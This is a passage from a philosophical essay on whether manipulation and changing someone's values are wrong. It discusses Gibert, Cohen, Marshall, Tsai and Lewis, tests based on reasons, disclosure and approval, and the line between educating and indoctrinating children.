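Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference, and not because of what it does to a person's reasoning. In her examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties so that the ties will seem cheap, and a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until the opponent starts taking reckless shots. Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong, though both make someone reason worse. She could say that the sister wronged her brother because he has a right not to be misled.

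Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that such sales and sporting tactics are morally controversial. He thinks that where they are acceptable, it may be because the conventions of a contest allow them. He also finds it ad hoc to recognise a right not to be misled, but no right not to be manipulated, without a general theory of rights. Sulking is also a problem for Gibert. If the friend goes silent whenever the meat-eater orders chicken, he seems to treat her badly, but it is hard to say which of her rights he infringes, since nobody has a right to a friend's conversation at dinner.

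### Whether anything can justify it

Suppose a woman has left a violent partner after long thought and is now tempted to go back. A friend tries to reason with her but can't persuade her. So he makes her feel much guiltier than he thinks she should about letting down the people who helped her move out, and she stays away.

If manipulation is always wrong, he shouldn't have done this, whatever would have happened to her otherwise. Few people accept that, just as few accept Kant's view that it is wrong to lie even to a would-be murderer.

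If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, there is always a reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. On this view, the woman's safety justifies what her friend did. He should still have used an honest method if one would have worked, and he may owe her an explanation later.

If manipulation is presumptively wrong, we should assume that it is wrong unless something about the situation removes the objection altogether. For example, a striker who feints to the left and shoots to the right owes the goalkeeper no justification, because feints are part of football. Marcia Baron holds that the presumption sometimes disappears in this way, and that where it doesn't, manipulation is only pro tanto wrong, meaning that other reasons can outweigh the objection.

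The woman never agreed to a game, so manipulating her seems more like a wrong that her safety outweighs. Her case is also hard to explain on the autonomy account, because the manipulation helped her stick to her own decision. A defender of that account can say that her friend reduced her control over her life for one evening and protected it for years. Renzo's account seems simpler here, because the steering itself counts against what the friend did, even though it led her where she had decided to go.

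Cohen doubts that there is even a presumption against manipulation. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), he describes an ordinary morning on which a man tells his small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, exaggerates his excuse for running late so that a sensitive colleague won't feel slighted, and gives his grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on good terms with him. Cohen counts all of these as manipulation. He thinks manipulation seems typically bad only because people have the extreme cases in mind, and that social life would stop working without the mild ones. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, he accepts that manipulation is often bad but denies that it is inherently bad.

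He also argues that no single wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. That alone doesn't prove his point, because each case might still contain at least one of these features. He needs a case with none of them, and the smile for the landlord may be one. But many people wouldn't call that smile manipulation, so the dispute is partly about how widely to use the word.

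His examples also concern moods and small decisions. The daughter gets dressed, and by lunchtime the trick no longer affects her. Manipulating someone's ultimate values affects thousands of their later choices and changes the standards they will use to judge those choices. A presumption against doing this could be justified even if most everyday manipulation is harmless.

### Four tests

To judge a method before using it, the sister could ask whether it gives her brother good reasons, whether it leaves him able to reconsider, whether it would still work if he found out about it, and whether he approves of it.

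A test based on good reasons rules out the sister's lie, since her brother changed because of a request that nobody made. It allows her to show him a fair selection of farm reports. But it also allows what James did, which was to drive his cousin to suicide with arguments that may have been sound. And it seems to rule out the brother's month with the hens, which gave him no argument. McDowell could say that the month showed him a reason, but the sister would still have to know that hens matter before she could tell whether her method was legitimate.

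The ability to reconsider is easier to check without settling who is right about hens. Some sects teach their members that every doubt is the voice of the devil. A member who fully believes this can no longer discover that the sect is wrong, whatever else it teaches. Phelps-Roper, by contrast, could still recognise a good objection from a stranger.

A good upbringing passes this test, even though it leaves most people unable to seriously consider keeping slaves. They can still follow an argument for slavery and say what is wrong with it, and a person doesn't have to be wavering about a value to be able to reconsider it. But the test gives the wrong answer about the sister's lie. Her brother might talk to the aunt at Christmas, discover the truth and go back to eating chicken. The lie hasn't damaged his ability to reconsider, so by this test his sister did nothing wrong.

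Disclosure catches the lie at once. She can't say "I made that up" and expect it to go on working. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend that governments steer people's choices through such things as default options, propose a public version of the test. A government shouldn't adopt a policy that it would be unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. (This relies on the government having some shame.)

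The test is too lenient, because nagging still works after it is disclosed. It can also be too strict. The meat-eater's aunt never comments on her niece's dinners, partly because she knows that a comment would put her niece off. If she announced this, her niece would feel watched and the tact would stop working, yet tact is hardly an abuse. One could repair the test by asking whether the person would object on finding out, instead of whether the method would still work. This would distinguish the niece, who would probably laugh, from the brother, who would be furious, but it would make the test depend on the person's approval.

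Whether a person approves of a change to her values is often a good guide to whether it was right to change them. A smoker who asks his friends to shame him whenever he lights up can't reasonably complain when they do. The students whose parents had withheld affection to get their way tended to resent their parents. But even wholehearted approval can mislead if the person approves only because whoever changed her made sure she would.

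### Approval that the change produces

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines a philosopher, Ann, who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. When Beth reflects on her new devotion to philosophy, she endorses it completely. She reflects as carefully as Ann does, but she is relying on values the brainwashers gave her.

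Beth's case is a problem for Harry Frankfurt's view that a person acts freely when she acts on a desire that she wants to be moved by. On this view, her freedom depends on how her desires fit together when she acts, not on where they came from. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) discusses the objection that a manipulated person could meet this condition and still seem unfree. Frankfurt accepted that such a person could be free. That may be a defensible account of Beth's freedom, but it doesn't excuse the dean for manipulating her.

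Cyr's discussion centres on Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful*, whose narrator has lost the ability to feel pleasure because of an illness and its treatment. A surgical implant restores that ability and lets him adjust how much he enjoys different things. Nobody is tricking him, but he faces Beth's difficulty while changing his own likings. He has to decide what to like, and the likings he would naturally consult are among those he is adjusting.

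Later approval is therefore weak evidence that a change was good when the method would have produced approval anyway. Suppose the friend thinks a change in the meat-eater's values is as likely to be for the worse as for the better. Suppose also that, after ordinary conversations, 80 per cent of people who change for the better are glad of it, and so are 40 per cent of those who change for the worse. If the meat-eater says she is glad, the probability that she changed for the better rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, because 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) is about 0.67. A perfect brainwasher would make everyone glad whichever way they changed, so her gladness would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

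Bernard Williams defended a similar principle about political power. He argued that if a regime's own coercive power makes people accept its justification, their acceptance doesn't count in the regime's favour.

Most changes are much less thorough than Beth's. After his month with the hens, the brother still despises bullies, loves his sister and hates waste. He can use these older values to judge the new one, and might conclude that he has become sentimental. If he approves of the new value instead, that is some evidence in favour of the change, and the evidence is stronger the more of his older values the change left intact.

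Asking for approval beforehand avoids the circle, because the change hasn't happened yet. It works well for the smoker. But it also rules out any improvement that a person's present values would lead her to refuse. The neighbour who cares nothing for animals would refuse to become someone who does, and a slave owner might have refused to become an abolitionist. Even a willing person, like Callard's music student, may not know what she is approving.

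A person's earlier and later approval can also conflict. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who means to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears that age will make him selfish, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he decides that his youthful ideals were foolish, and he does beg her. His younger self thought that an older man who said this would be corrupt. He is sincere at both ages, so his approval can't settle which view is right.

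A person can instead approve or disapprove of the process. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she been paying attention. He also required that nothing had interfered with her ability to reflect on it. Beth presumably would have resisted the brainwashers. Her opinion of them now can't be relied on, because they could have made her grateful to them too. Christman's extra condition is meant to exclude that sort of gratitude, but applying it requires an independent idea of what counts as interference, so approval isn't a sufficient test by itself.

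Still, approving the process in advance has a clear advantage over approving the result. The meat-eater could tell her friend that he may argue with her, lend her films and take her to a farm of her choosing, but may not lie or sulk. She would be approving only his methods, so the outcome wouldn't have to be one she approves of now. And since she would give permission before her values changed, he couldn't have obtained it by changing them. This seems the most useful form of approval, though few people discuss such terms.

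### Whether honest persuasion needs a justification

Even honest argument may need justification. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that trying to argue people out of their political beliefs is disrespectful unless something about the situation shows otherwise. He assumes that people keep these beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to family or friends, and that they take pride in them as proof that they can weigh evidence well. He admits that nobody knows how many beliefs fit this description.

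Suppose the meat-eater grew up among pig farmers. Her belief that farms treat pigs decently keeps her on good terms with her parents, and she prides herself on knowing more about farming than her friends in town. On Marshall's argument, a friend who wants to change her mind has three options, all bad.

- He can ignore what the belief does for her and simply present his evidence. This is insensitive, because he interferes with something she is doing for a perfectly decent purpose.
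- He can say openly that she believes it to keep the peace at home. This is uncivil, because it insults her judgment.
- He can quietly take her needs into account, for example by making her feel that she will still belong somewhere if she changes her mind. This is manipulative, because he has to hide what he is doing to avoid insulting her.

Marshall's main example of quiet manipulation is deep canvassing. The canvassers listen without judging, which suggests that they are open-minded about the subject, though their task is to change the voter's attitude. They also don't mention that their training draws on research into why stories meet less resistance than arguments. He accepts that protecting vulnerable people may justify the method, but thinks some moral objection to it remains.

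Marshall imagines a cousin who plans to drive to a white supremacist convention and dares you to stop him, to show that an invitation doesn't settle the matter. If you hide his keys, you may still owe him an apology. But hiding the keys keeps the cousin at home whatever he thinks, whereas an argument leaves the meat-eater free to reject it. Marshall could reply that a skilled arguer can take apart someone's whole outlook and leave her devastated, even if she asked for the argument. That does happen, and it is a reason to stop when someone is in distress, but it doesn't show that an ordinary argument at dinner interferes with anybody.

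Some philosophers think that refusing to argue with someone is more disrespectful than arguing. Matthew Ferkany defends presenting even an angry uncle with facts and pointing out his inconsistencies. Neil Levy holds that nothing respects people's agency more than giving them arguments and evidence. A friend who decided that a meat-eater was too fragile to hear about sow crates would be treating her like a child.

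Marshall favours persuasion and partly agrees. He mentions William Talbott's defence of manipulation, which is that a person's most reliable judgment about her own good would endorse it, but he doubts that this often applies to beliefs that tie people to their social groups. The defence also faces the difficulty about approval. Marshall prefers to look for gentler methods. The friend could try to shift the meat-eater's confidence slightly, or ask questions out of real curiosity. The blues musician Daryl Davis, who is black, approached the Ku Klux Klan leader Roger Kelly because he wanted to understand him. They talked for years, and Kelly eventually left the Klan. Marshall adds that such curiosity takes time and is much harder for people who have faced racism all their lives.

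George Tsai, whose work Marshall draws on, argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that offering someone good reasons can be paternalistic. It is paternalistic when the speaker offers them for her benefit, because he doubts that she can find or weigh them herself, and before she has had a chance to try. Suppose the meat-eater is thinking over whether to go vegetarian for her health, and her friend sends her a ranked list of considerations that evening. Even if all of them are sound, he has taken over thinking that was hers to do.

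The friend may only need to wait until she asks, or until she has had time to think. Tsai also allows that the relationship matters, and close friends can often say things that would be presumptuous from a stranger. His worry has less force when the friend is arguing for the sake of the pigs. Paternalism is interference with someone for her own good, so a person who objects to what she does to others isn't being paternalistic, though he may still be condescending. Marshall's worry applies whether the friend is arguing for her sake or for the pigs', but neither worry gives him a reason to keep quiet about pigs for ever.

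### Children

A three-year-old can't agree to how her values are changed, and she has few settled values to consult. Her parents will shape her values whatever they do. If they never mention animals, she will still learn how to regard them from what her parents feed her. They also can't simply rely on her approval when she is grown, because she will judge her upbringing by values it gave her.

Joel Feinberg pointed out in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that a child can't create her own character from nothing, since she would already need a character to choose with. But she has a temperament and some inclinations of her own from the start, he says, and as she grows, parents can take these into account and give her a larger part in shaping her character. He thought parents should also keep important options open until she is old enough to choose among them.

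Philosophers of education usually distinguish education from indoctrination by how adults teach or what they are trying to achieve. The distinction can't depend only on whether adults give reasons, because a toddler who pulls the dog's tail has to be stopped even if she is too young to follow an explanation. R. M. Hare therefore focused on the adult's aim, and thought that indoctrination begins when adults try to stop children from becoming able to think for themselves about moral questions. A mother who says "Don't, it hurts him" is giving an order, but also pointing to a reason that her daughter will later be able to examine.

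Under Ivan Snook's 1972 definition, which also concerns aims, a teacher indoctrinates if he intends his pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. This fits a schoolmaster who punishes every awkward question. It is less convincing for a kindly teacher who wants his pupils to think but is so charming that none of them ever disagrees with him. He has no bad intention, yet his pupils may end up as unable to reconsider their beliefs as the schoolmaster's. It seems best to judge teachers by their aims, and teaching also by its effects on pupils.

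In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis says that a Roman father who told his son it was sweet and fitting to die for his country believed it, and was passing on a feeling he shared. Lewis argues that a modern teacher who thinks such feelings have no basis must either talk his pupils out of them or instil them because they are useful to other people. He compares the older kind of teacher to a grown bird teaching young ones to fly, and the newer kind to a poultry-keeper who shapes young birds for "purposes of which the birds know nothing".

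Lewis feared that people he called conditioners would eventually be able to decide what future generations felt guilty about. They couldn't consult conscience when deciding, because conscience would be one of the things they were designing, so they could only follow their own impulses. This is Beth's case extended to everyone, with nobody who holds the old values left to object.

His contrast explains why it is troubling for a parent to raise a child to be obedient and self-sacrificing merely because such children are convenient. But a value isn't safe to pass on just because the parent shares it. Parents who take their children to picket funerals may believe the messages on their signs. Lewis could say that they have broken with what he called the Tao, a body of moral teaching that he found in many civilisations and that includes duties to parents, children and strangers. But most of those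 civilisations also kept slaves, so their agreement on a value doesn't show that it is safe to pass on.

Lewis allowed that people could improve a moral tradition from within. He thought that moving from "don't do to others what you wouldn't want done to you" to "do as you would be done by" was a real advance, and that people who accepted the first rule could recognise it as one. He compared it to telling a man who likes fresh vegetables to grow his own, whereas throwing out the whole tradition was more like telling him to eat bricks. Opponents of slavery could often argue from within the tradition, and so can someone who asks why we should be kind to dogs but not to other animals. It is less clear what Lewis could say to a child whose family had taught her a narrow or cruel version of the tradition, unless she also met people who had learned a different one.

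Suppose the meat-eater's five-year-old daughter asks what bacon is. Her mother can tell her the truth gently, give her own view, and mention that the girl's great-aunt disagrees. She can also take the girl to see the hens. At fifteen the girl may decide that her mother is wrong, whether she objects to eating meat more than her mother does or less, and her mother should be ready to hear why.
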